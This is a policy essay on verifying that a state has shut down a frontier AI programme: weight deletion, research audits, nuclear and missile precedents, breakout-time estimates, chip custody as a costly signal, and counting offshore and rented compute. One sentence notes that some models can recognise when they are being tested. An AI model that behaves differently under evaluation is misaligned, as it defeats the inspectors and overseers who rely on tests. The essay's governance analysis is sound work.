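Supervised deletion would be fairly simple. The developer would list every copy of each model, including backups and the snapshots saved during training. Inspectors would check the files against any hashes recorded when they were saved, then watch staff wipe or shred the drives. They could be confident that those copies were gone, but they could not rule out an unlisted copy made earlier.

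Copies of a model are cheap to store and easy to move, since even a trillion-parameter model fits on a $90 drive. Developers also routinely make many copies, for backups and for the servers that answer users' questions. If a developer has published the weights, other people may still have them after it deletes its own copies.

Deleting the weights too early could make verification harder. Inspectors would need snapshots of the weights to rerun parts of the state's past training and check that the state had stayed within the limit. The state should therefore keep the snapshots until the inspectors have finished.

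Scher and Thiergart suggest another approach, which is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and to monitor that data centre closely. This would suit a state that wants to keep using its models, but it would not cover a copy that was already outside the data centre.

Founders would do better to assume that at least one copy of the model survives and ask what the state could do with it. Running the model for many users takes a lot of chips, and training a much better one usually takes more. An old copy also matters less as the project's own models improve. The exception is a model that can do AI research by itself, because a state that secretly kept one could use it to do much of the work of its former research staff.

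### Checking that research has stopped

Research is harder to observe than training because it can need little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had made about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want more chips to test its results, which could make the team easier to detect.

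Scher, a researcher at MIRI, catalogues 28 measures. Eight are aimed at secret projects, 12 at declared organisations that could easily do forbidden research, five at monitored chips, and three at preventing dangerous models and methods from spreading. The ones most relevant to closure are:

- **Interviews.** Inspectors ask researchers and officials what they have worked on since the ban took effect.
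- **Whistleblower rewards.** An American programme for reporting financial crime pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also consider asylum for informants and their families.
- **Financial intelligence.** Agencies look for unexplained hiring and chip rentals.
- **Code review.** An AI system reads a laboratory's code and experiment logs, and reports only possible violations to the inspectors.
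- **Review of permitted training.** Inspectors examine the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for techniques that nobody has previously declared or published.

The review of permitted training could help expose a covert project because the project would be short of chips. A team with a small hidden cluster might discover a better training method but need a large, monitored data centre to make full use of it. If the method then appeared in the training code, inspectors could ask where it came from. The review would miss a method that the state used only on hidden chips.

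Inspectors could also test a state's models over time. If the models improved even though the state had supposedly stopped both large training runs and research, the state would need to explain why. Scher treats such improvement only as a reason to investigate, partly because some models can recognise that they are being tested.

Scher is "uncertain about how easy it will be" for countries to verify such restrictions. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective ways to find secret projects, and governments could start using both soon. Checks on what chips are doing need much more development. Scher ranks the measures by informal judgement and gives no detection rates.

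Scher also guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. Most companies and researchers would probably obey such a law, but the estimate is of little use for judging a government that orders the research itself.

The much shorter article on research verification in MIRI's draft, which Scher co-wrote, names three possible methods: interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, and auditors stationed inside selected organisations. An earlier version, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also included monitoring researchers' whereabouts. The draft's next article covers whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and challenge inspections. Scher's later paper adds most of the automated checks, which could be less intrusive because people would see only the suspicious results.

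Employment checks look practical for a single applicant. MIRI's draft estimates that the world's leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total, and the reports on three leading Chinese models list between 168 and 199 contributors each. Inspectors could follow a few hundred people through payroll and tax records. They would have more trouble with a new team whose members had never published anything.

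Former staff would also need other work. MIRI's draft cites the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. An AGI project could also hire some of an applicant's researchers itself, if it trusted them with its secrets.

An AGI project would need to change two details of MIRI's draft. The draft lets a researcher's home government oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, which could make it dangerous for the researcher to report a violation. It also lets inspectors enter a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if every member of its executive council agrees. The first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself, and founders should not give an applicant that power.

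### South Africa's production records

South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before inspectors knew that it had any. According to VERTIC (2021), a nonprofit that works on verification, South Africa is the only case in which anyone has tried to verify how much bomb material an enrichment programme made outside international safeguards.

South Africa's government decided in November 1989 to stop making nuclear weapons. It had six complete devices and parts of a seventh. Workers took them apart and melted down the highly enriched uranium. The country accepted full safeguards in September 1991, and its first declaration included the uranium but did not mention the weapons.

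The IAEA then had to establish whether South Africa had declared all its uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type needed for a bomb, and leaves behind depleted uranium that contains less of it. Inspectors could therefore draw up a balance:

uranium-235 fed into the plant = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

At first the uranium figures did not balance at either of the country's two enrichment plants. The pilot plant had made the bomb material. Its operators had measured the enriched uranium properly but had no formal system for measuring the depleted uranium, which they considered nearly worthless. The gap could have come from poor bookkeeping or from missing bomb material.

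Even so, the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence that the declaration was incomplete. The inspectors had visited every place they asked to see, including Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari desert. There they looked round a metal shed and were told that the air force used it as a store and workshop. They found no evidence of nuclear testing.

Six months later, on 24 March 1993, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and given them up. Vastrap turned out to have two deep shafts, which engineers had prepared for nuclear tests in the 1970s and then abandoned. In recollections published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, inspector Demetrius Perricos later said the team had found more highly enriched uranium than the country's research reactor could explain. He said the team would have had to disclose this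 if the government had not confessed, but the 1992 report contains no such warning.

The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how inspectors reconstructed the programme's history after the announcement. They examined many thousands of operating and shutdown records from the pilot enrichment plant, along with technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to its design. From these they estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and the result was consistent with the declared amount.

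The inspectors then compared the records of the agency that made the uranium with those of the company that built the weapons, and found that the company had returned all the highly enriched uranium. They interviewed the main staff and matched the identification numbers on surviving parts with the weapons' logbooks. South Africa let them visit every site they requested and gave them a standing invitation to return.

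The evidence still had gaps. Officials had destroyed most of the classified documents in the week before the announcement, and nobody had kept records of how workers dismantled the first device. South Africa also said it had disabled some computerised testing equipment by destroying the software. The IAEA attributed this claim to the government and did not describe checking it.

The IAEA said only that it was "reasonable to conclude" that South Africa's uranium figures were consistent. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the agency did not include South Africa among the states whose nuclear material was all in peaceful use until its statement for 2010, 19 years after the safeguards agreement. South Africa caused part of the delay by not adopting the Additional Protocol until 2002.

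AI programmes leave records such as electricity bills, chip purchases, job schedules and the history of changes to code. Inspectors could use these to estimate how much computation a programme could have performed, then compare that with the work the state declared. For example, 50,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed for two years could have performed about 1.3×10^27 operations. If the declared work accounts for 1.0×10^27, the remaining 3×10^26 could be explained by idle time and failed experiments, or by the training of a secret frontier model.

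Good logs could narrow that gap, as records of chemical losses helped to do in South Africa. An applicant should therefore give inspectors its records before it dismantles anything. But the South African inspectors also had uranium they could weigh and test. If AI inspectors suspected that the missing computation had produced a model, they would have nothing comparable to measure, and finding one copy would not rule out a second.

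### Giving up missiles to gain membership

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a closer precedent for making closure a condition of entry. Seven governments founded it in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and new members need the agreement of all existing ones. In its *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993), the Clinton administration said it would support membership for countries that follow nonproliferation standards, enforce export controls and "abandon offensive ballistic missile programs".

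In practice, the United States asked applicants to the Missile Technology Control Regime to give up ballistic missiles that could carry 500 kg for at least 300 km, unless they were recognised nuclear powers, but it made exceptions, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. Ukraine kept its Scud missiles when it joined in 1998, and South Korea won permission in 2001 to develop missiles with ranges of up to 300 km. India joined in 2016 without giving up its long-range missiles (Spector 2018, *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*). Founders of an AGI project would probably face similar pressure to make exceptions for important applicants.

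Argentina had been developing a missile called the Condor II with Egypt and Iraq. In 1991 President Carlos Menem created a civilian space agency by decree and put it under his direct authority. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and other threats, the decree required all the missile's parts to be dismantled or converted and its scientists to be transferred. The United States offered to sponsor Argentina's membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime if Argentina handed over all the sensitive material.

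A large shipment left for Spain in January 1993. A chronology by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies quotes an assurance that all of it had been "duly controlled by Spanish experts" at loading. But the United States said important parts were missing, and sources cited by the Los Angeles Times (1993) said hard-line air force officers were holding them back. After American pressure, the government produced the parts, including two guidance systems and three computers, and sent them to Spain in September. Argentina joined the regime that year.

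The experts at the dock could check what was in the crates, but they couldn't tell from that what was still in Argentina. The case also shows that a government can sincerely want to close a programme without controlling everyone who works on it. An engineer who disagreed with closing an AI programme could hide the weights in a desk drawer, which is easier than hiding a missile guidance system. American officials eventually got the missing missile parts, but the founders of an AGI project could never be sure that they had collected every copy of a model.

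Argentina had believable reasons to stop. NTI reports that the country's funding arrangement with Iraq had broken down, the missile regime had made expertise harder to obtain, and the United States was offering computer and nuclear technology in return. Spector thinks that changes of leadership, better security and a desire for closer ties with the West helped nearly all the regime's successes. A good explanation for closing a programme lowers inspectors' initial suspicion. A state that gave up a successful AI programme for no obvious reason would deserve closer scrutiny.

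### Breakout time

Since founders cannot prove that nothing remains, a better question is how much time they would have if the state changed its mind. Breakout time is how long a state would need to resume a prohibited programme after deciding to do so, measured up to the point at which it has the model that the rules were meant to prevent. Roughly:

breakout time = time to restart + time to train

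A restart takes as long as its slowest step, which might be powering up the chips, rebuilding a data centre or bringing back the staff. To be safe, founders need this breakout time to be longer than the time they would need to detect the restart, agree on a response and carry it out.

Suppose those three steps take six months in all, and a state could switch sealed chips back on in one month. If it had dismantled its data centre, it would also have to rebuild. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at about four months. For a run of 10^26 operations at 40% of peak speed, the times would be:

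| What the state still has | Restart | Training | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, sealed in place | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months |
| 100,000 chips, data centre dismantled | 4 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| 10,000 chips, sealed in place | 1 month | 9½ months | 10½ months |

Only the state with 10,000 chips would give the founders enough time. This is the main argument for removing chips as well as sealing them. But the margin would not last. If algorithms became six times more efficient in a year, training would take less than seven weeks and the breakout time would fall to under three months.

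A growing stock of chips has a similar effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which a leading country and a rival both pause development while their computing power doubles every six months. If the rival secretly resumed on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level, but if it waited two years, it would need less than six months, even though the gap between the two countries' models had not changed. A check that took ten months to expose the violation would be fast enough if the rival resumed on the first day but too slow if it resumed a year later.

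Gan's inputs are illustrative, and some are borrowed from an AI Futures Project scenario. The founders of an AGI project would normally keep developing AI, so a state that had closed its programme would fall further behind. But the model fits the months in which the project might pause.

In the same model, the monitoring needed to deter cheating doubles when the rival's catch-up time halves. Founders can therefore make up for weak inspections by lengthening the breakout time. But they should aim for more than deterrence, because with Gan's figures, a 32% chance of detecting a violation in time is just enough to make cheating unprofitable, and a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

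Founders could lengthen the breakout time by limiting the chips a state keeps and buys, dismantling the fast connections between them, and helping its researchers into other jobs. Inspectors could check these measures repeatedly, but they could never confirm that every copy of a model was gone. Inspectors in South Africa used a similar standard. One of their conditions for counting a weapons part as destroyed was that restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than starting again. They applied the same principle to the test shafts, which they accepted as useless after engineers had filled them with sand and reinforced concrete plugs.

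If a state could prove that its programme was gone, it would need to do so only once. A state that relied instead on a long breakout time would have to accept inspections and limits on its chips indefinitely, and might reasonably expect better privileges in return.

These conditions also cannot undo what the state had already achieved. If it had a frontier model when it closed its programme and secretly kept a copy, it could return to that level as soon as it had enough chips to run the model. Limits on chips would mainly delay further progress. A state that closed its programme before it had a model capable of AI research could therefore offer the founders a much more reliable commitment than one that closed it afterwards.

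## Would placing chips in international custody show good faith?

Custody here means any arrangement that gives someone other than the owner physical control of the chips or the power to block their use. A state that places most of its chips in custody lengthens its breakout time, whatever its intentions. An applicant might also hope that doing so would convince founders that it intends to keep its commitments.

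### When a costly act is informative

Honest and dishonest states will both promise to obey the rules, because they lose nothing by doing so. A costly signal is an act with a large enough downside that a state planning to cheat would be unlikely to copy it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies these costs by when they arise and whether they depend on what the state does later. The examples here apply that scheme to chips.

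| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Depends on later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Shipping chips abroad |
| Instalment | Over time | No | Paying for inspections every year |
| Reducible | At once, with a chance to recover it | Yes | A deposit of chips, safe as long as the state complies |
| Tied hands | Later, and only after a breach | Yes | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |

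Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a cost is weak evidence of restraint if a state bears it regardless of how it later behaves. They discuss how the United States could reassure its rivals, but the argument also applies to a state seeking to join the project. Suppose membership is worth $5 billion to any state, and a secret programme would be worth another $10 billion to a cheat. An honest state would pay up to $5 billion to join, and a cheat up to $15 billion. Any entry fee high enough to deter the cheat would therefore also deter honest states.

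In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues more generally that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy states will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A plain entry fee seems not to meet this condition.

A deposit is more promising, because a state loses it only after a breach. Leaving aside the loss of membership, cheating stops being worthwhile when:

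chance of forfeiture × value of the deposit > gain from cheating

If a state would gain $10 billion by cheating and had a 30% chance of forfeiting its deposit, the deposit would have to exceed $33 billion to deter it, or about 1.1 million H100s at $30,000 each. If the chance were 95%, about 350,000 would be enough. Few applicants could offer even that, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. For most states, much of the deterrence would have to come from the threat of losing membership.

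The gain from cheating is also very hard to estimate. Patell and Guest warn that a sum which looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country that had acquired powerful AI.

Quek tested the four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults recruited online. High costs of every kind made a signal more credible, but among low costs only reducible ones did. The results are mildly encouraging for deposits. However, the participants were ordinary people judging signals of resolve, and officials judging a promise of restraint might react differently.

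Custody combines these costs. Moving the chips is a sunk cost, and slower or restricted use is an instalment cost. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, likewise treats tools that account for chips in data centres as an instalment cost. The threat of forfeiture is the most useful part of custody. It changes what a state would gain by cheating, even if it reveals little about what the state privately wants.

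Custody can also stop a state from using its chips for a secret training run, which only a cheat would need. An honest state loses little if it can still run its companies' models on the chips while they are held abroad.

### Who could use the chips, and who could keep them

The forms of custody differ mainly in who physically controls the chips. The times in the table are rough estimates because custody of AI chips has only been proposed.

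| Form | Who can use the chips | Who can seize or disable them | How fast the owner could take them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to another country | The owner, remotely | The host government, at once | Only with the host's consent, or by force |
| Sealed at home | Nobody | Nobody outside the state | Hours to break the seals, perhaps a month to resume training |
| Monitored at home | The owner, for permitted work | Nobody outside the state | At once |
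| Shared keys | The owner, with the other key holders' approval | Key holders can refuse approval | As long as it takes to break the lock |
| Kill switch | The owner | Whoever holds the switch | As long as it takes to remove the switch |
| Leased to the project | The project | Whichever government controls the site | At the end of the lease, or sooner if the chips are still at home |
| Sold to the project | The project | Whichever government controls the site | Never by right, but quickly if they are still at home |

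Patell and Guest favour holding chips abroad indefinitely while the owner uses them remotely. If the custodian had to return the chips on a fixed date, a state could wait until it had them back and then break its promise. Remote use makes an open-ended deposit easier for the owner to accept, though the host would have to check that the owner was not using the chips for a prohibited run.

A strong state might try to recover its chips by force. The custodian could destroy them as soon as it noticed the attempt, so a state planning an attack on someone else would have to strike the custodian at the same time. Patell and Guest consider this only a partial answer.

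Seals and monitoring would probably show founders if a state took back chips held on its own territory, but could not prevent it. Shared keys are meant to both reveal and prevent this. Belfield's multiparty control requires every party to approve a frontier run, so any one founder could keep an applicant's chips idle by refusing. An applicant would probably want a rule that let a majority of key holders approve a run.

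A kill switch leaves the chips running until someone turns them off. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the project's own data centres. If an applicant's chips had a switch that relied on an outside signal, the applicant could block the signal by cutting the cable.

Offline licensing, one of the mechanisms in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), could avoid that problem. A chip would stop working if the key holders did not renew its licence. A state with a good laboratory might still bypass the licence check. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI estimates that controls able to withstand a state acting covertly are two to five years away.

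A lease or sale would give the project computing power and the applicant money. The applicant could spend that money on new chips, so a sale is weak evidence of good faith unless the agreement also limits purchases. Forethought's scheme would complicate such limits, because it offers members the right to buy frontier chips.

Forethought also mentions that other democracies could put pressure on the United States by buying as many chips as they can and promising to use them only in an international project. Those states could easily reverse the promise until they handed the chips over.

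### Collecting a country's chips

MIRI's draft agreement contains the fullest plan for gathering chips in controlled places. It would require every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days after the agreement takes effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

The process would work roughly as follows:

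1. Each state finds its chips through compulsory reporting, sales records and, if necessary, police investigations.
2. Large data centres stay where they are and accept monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.
3. Other members observe the moves and check the inventories.
4. The state submits a register of chips, serial numbers, sites and connections, and updates it at least every 90 days.
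5. After that, it gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips and waits for approval. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

Private owners would keep legal title. In the United States, the government could also take chips for public use if it paid compensation.

Most of this is monitoring of chips on the state's own territory, so the state would keep physical possession of them. MIRI's draft compensates for that partly by making the chips easier to disable. Possible measures include hardware that would let the agreement's executive council switch chips off remotely if it could not verify compliance. Concentrating the chips would also make them easier to watch and, as a last resort, to attack.

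The 16-chip limit suits MIRI's very low training thresholds. Under favourable assumptions, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations, above which a training run would require approval, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. An AGI project that capped training runs at 10^25 operations could set a higher chip limit. A cluster of 100 chips running at 40% of peak speed would take about eight years to reach that cap. The project would still need to limit the total number of exempt chips, because 1,000 such clusters would contain 100,000 chips.

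MIRI's draft requires every party to consolidate its chips, so doing so would reveal little about a state's motives. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also lets the executive council make a violator give up AI hardware. Handing over chips as a punishment is even weaker evidence of good faith. An applicant that handed them over before anyone could compel it would have a better claim to good faith.

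### How quickly the gesture loses value

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles roughly every nine months.

Suppose an applicant has 50,000 H100-equivalents, places them all in custody, and keeps buying more. If its past and future purchases follow the same trend, its total stock also doubles every nine months.

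| Time since the transfer | Chips in custody | Chips outside custody | Share in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 50,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 9 months | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50% |
| 18 months | 50,000 | 150,000 | 25% |
| 36 months | 50,000 | 750,000 | 6% |

A real applicant might buy chips more slowly, and Epoch AI sees some signs that worldwide growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant. But even at half this pace, the state's stock of chips would double in 18 months, and half of it would then be outside custody.

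Founders should therefore ask for a rule about new purchases as well as a transfer of existing chips. A rule requiring a state to keep 90% of its chips in custody would be too loose, because the remaining 10% would grow with the total. A fixed ceiling on chips outside custody, such as 10,000 H100-equivalents, would be safer, but founders would have to lower it as algorithms improved.

The deposit also loses value as the chips age. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could add to its deposit as its economy grows, which might keep the threat of forfeiture meaningful.

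Hidden compute is a more serious problem. Suppose a state places 100,000 declared chips abroad, continues to use them remotely, and secretly keeps another 20,000. The hidden chips could perform 10^26 operations in about five months. If the state has a 30% chance of losing its $3 billion deposit, its expected loss is $900 million, which it might consider a reasonable price for a frontier model. An honest state could make the same offer, so other states couldn't tell from the offer alone whether it was made in good faith.

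In its draft, MIRI rejects voluntary submission of chips partly because it predicts that the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some. Founders should judge an offer by how many chips the state could still have outside custody. If sales records and searches show that at most 2,000 chips, or 2% of the state's total, could be missing, placing the rest in custody is a substantial commitment.

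### What Iran and Ukraine received

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six major powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme. That December it shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in exchange for natural uranium. Iran also stored its surplus centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at home under IAEA monitoring. The Obama administration estimated that the agreement as a whole lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

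Iran received sanctions relief in January 2016. The United States withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. In July 2019 Iran exceeded the agreed ceiling on its uranium stock, and by June 2025 the IAEA estimated that it had more than 400 kg enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Iran did this without getting back the uranium in Russia, because it had kept the ability to make more. An applicant that gave up its chips might similarly keep its suppliers.

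The agreement also had an automatic penalty, which Patell and Guest describe as a partial precedent for AI. If a participant reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, the old UN sanctions would return unless the council voted to continue the relief, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

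Ukraine gave up a larger arsenal and could not rebuild it as easily. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory. Moscow still controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine could not readily use the weapons. This makes it harder to tell whether the transfer showed good faith, because a state loses less by giving up weapons that another state controls. The same would be true of handing over chips that already needed a foreign licence to run.

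In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that the nuclear warheads in Ukraine would go to Russia for dismantling. In the first stage, which was to take ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads and Russia would provide reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Ukraine also received American aid and, in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders.

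The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The fuel and aid were useful regardless, but the assurances depended on how governments would behave once they had what they wanted. Historians disagree about whether Ukraine could have kept a working arsenal, so the security it gave up is hard to estimate. An applicant would still notice that Ukraine handed its weapons to the country that later invaded it.

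### What an applicant could lose

An applicant that transferred its chips would be giving up leverage in return for promises. Before the transfer, it has something the founders want. Afterwards, the host government could keep the chips, or threaten to cut off access to them during an unrelated trade dispute. Under Forethought's voting rules, the United States could not lawfully order a forfeiture alone, but a government with the chips on its soil could ignore the vote.

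A larger deposit is more tempting for the host to seize. Forfeited chips could be disabled or destroyed so that the host gained no computing power from a false accusation. The host might still benefit from weakening a rival, so an independent panel should have to confirm a breach before any chips are forfeited. In the meantime, the host could suspend the owner's access, which is much easier to reverse.

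An applicant could also spread its chips among several countries. If five countries held equal shares, one hostile government could take only a fifth of the deposit. But the founders would need all five to act after a real breach, and a friendly host might refuse. Automatic forfeiture would avoid this, but a rival could try to fake the evidence that triggers it. Patell and Guest note that the greater the penalty, the more certain a state will want to be that nobody can fake the evidence.

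The agreement would also need terms for leaving. An applicant is unlikely to hand over chips that it can never recover, but a quick return would defeat the purpose. A notice period longer than the time founders need to respond could address both problems. If the founders needed six months, the custodian might return the chips a year after the applicant gave notice, provided the panel had found no breach.

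Staged transfers would reduce the risk on both sides. An applicant state could move a tenth of its chips and send more only after founders had delivered the first privileges. But founders would wait longer for a meaningful reduction in the state's computing power. New purchases would also need to go into custody from the first day, or the state's stock outside custody could grow faster than the transfers reduced it.

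## How should rented, offshore and proxy computing power be counted?

An applicant state could place every chip on its territory in custody and still train a frontier model. Its companies can own data centres abroad or rent chips in other countries over the internet, either directly or through an intermediary with no obvious connection to them. A compute declaration limited to national territory would leave out all of these chips.

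Many Chinese companies have settled on training their models abroad and running them at home, according to people in the data-centre industry cited in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of training on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. If that is true, a count of the chips in China would have missed the run, even though the finished weights could have reached China within a day.

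According to the same report, contracted data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor is more than 2.3 gigawatts, up from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023. That could power about 1.6 million H100s if it all went to AI chips, though much of it surely serves other purposes and customers. In November three unnamed people told Reuters that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington tightened its rules (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026)).

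### Four ways to count the same chips

A hypothetical data centre in state A has 20,000 H100s. A firm from state B owns the building and the chips. A subsidiary of a firm from state C rents all the chips, and the parent firm is close to C's government.

| Counting rule | Who declares the chips | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A, where the building stands | C leaves out chips that its firm uses every day |
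| Ownership | B, the owner's home state | C leaves them out again, and B may know little about what they are computing |
| Control | C, if control means choosing the work; B, if it means being able to cut the customer off | Each state can pick the meaning that suits it |
| End use | C, if the parent firm gets the results; another state, if the subsidiary is working for a client there | Nobody declares idle chips, and the answer can change from week to week |

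The worst option would be to let each state choose its own rule, because states could then report honestly and still count the same chips more than once or miss them entirely. If A counted by location, B by ownership and C by control, the 20,000 chips would appear in the declarations as 60,000. They would not appear at all if A and C counted by ownership and B by location.

Inspectors could avoid both errors by listing each chip once, by serial number, with separate columns for the host state, owner, operator, customer and customer's ultimate parent. These can be different parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, noted in 2025 guidance that one company may own a data centre while others guard it, own the chips or use them (BIS).

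The founders could then draw different totals from the same list. Location is the natural basis for an inventory, because A decides who may enter the building. For a limit on training, they need to know how much computing power C's firms can use:

chips available to C's firms = chips in C − chips that foreigners rent there + chips that C's firms use abroad

Suppose C has 50,000 H100s at home and rents none of them to foreigners. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would take about 19 months to perform 10^27 operations. With the 20,000 in A as well, C's firms could do it in under 14 months.

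Estimating breakout time requires a third total. A's government could seize the chips, B's firm could cut off its customer and use them itself, and C's firm could keep using them until someone stopped it. The founders might therefore reasonably count all 20,000 against each state. This double counting is harmless as long as nobody adds the three figures to estimate the world's supply.

The parent firm's closeness to C's government should not affect the count. If only state-controlled firms counted, C could describe the parent as private, and inspectors would have to prove otherwise. It is simpler to make C responsible for every firm based there, as MIRI's draft does for prohibited research. Closeness matters more when the renter is a proxy, a firm based elsewhere that secretly works for C.

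### What American law counts

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese firm that could not buy a chip under US export law could therefore usually rent remote access to one.

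The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 for a bill that would give BIS explicit power over remote access (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). BIS then used its existing powers to issue an interim rule, which took effect on 19 November.

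Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If C were China, registering the subsidiary in A would make no difference. The rule also covers data centres that take on such customers later. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027.

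"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations and about a century to perform 10^27. The American threshold is therefore low enough to be useful even if an AGI project adopted a much stricter training limit than Forethought's.

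Another part of the rule counts chips by location and ownership. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Two identical chips in neighbouring buildings in Johor, Malaysia, could therefore face different rules if they have different owners.

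It is too early to say how well any of this works. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable. An AGI project could borrow the rule's test of where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered. But the American rule restricts China and does not require anyone to add up the computing power that Chinese firms use abroad.

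The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, gave many countries an allowance of chips. Chips sold under an ordinary licence counted against the host country's allowance, but once a company gained a special authorisation, its chips counted against the company's own allowance instead (BIS). The number of chips in a country could therefore have kept growing while the country stayed within its limit.

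### Trusted data centres and the Gulf

The closest existing model for an approved foreign host is the Data Center Validated End User programme, which BIS set up in October 2024. It is meant to make exports to vetted data centres in certain countries quick and reliable (BIS, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024).

These data centres' inventory logs would help an AGI project, but the data centres report only every six months. In that time, the 20,000 H100s in the hypothetical case could perform about 1.3×10^26 operations at 40% of peak speed, enough to train a frontier model. The project would want monthly reports, or an immediate notice whenever a customer rented a large block of chips.

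In November 2025 the US Commerce Department also authorised G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, a Saudi AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements. These approvals apply to companies, so they do not limit the total number of chips in either country. Avellar and Grunewald report that G42 is developing a framework to show how customers use computing power within Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. A similar framework could help a Gulf state that applied to join an AGI project, though the project's founders would want someone other than G42 to check the results.

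### Who is the customer?

To count rented computing power by customer, inspectors rely on the cloud company to know who its customers are. Banks face a similar problem and call their solution "know your customer". Avellar and Grunewald describe a stricter version for chip sales, which could also apply to rentals. The seller would collect the customer's registration number, directors, major shareholders and intended use, then check the names against sanctions and export-control lists.

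The seller would also look for the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. Suppose the firm from C owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the subsidiary. The firm's financial interest in the subsidiary is only 36%, but it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels. A seller that multiplied the stakes and checked only whether the result exceeded 50% would wrongly clear the subsidiary.

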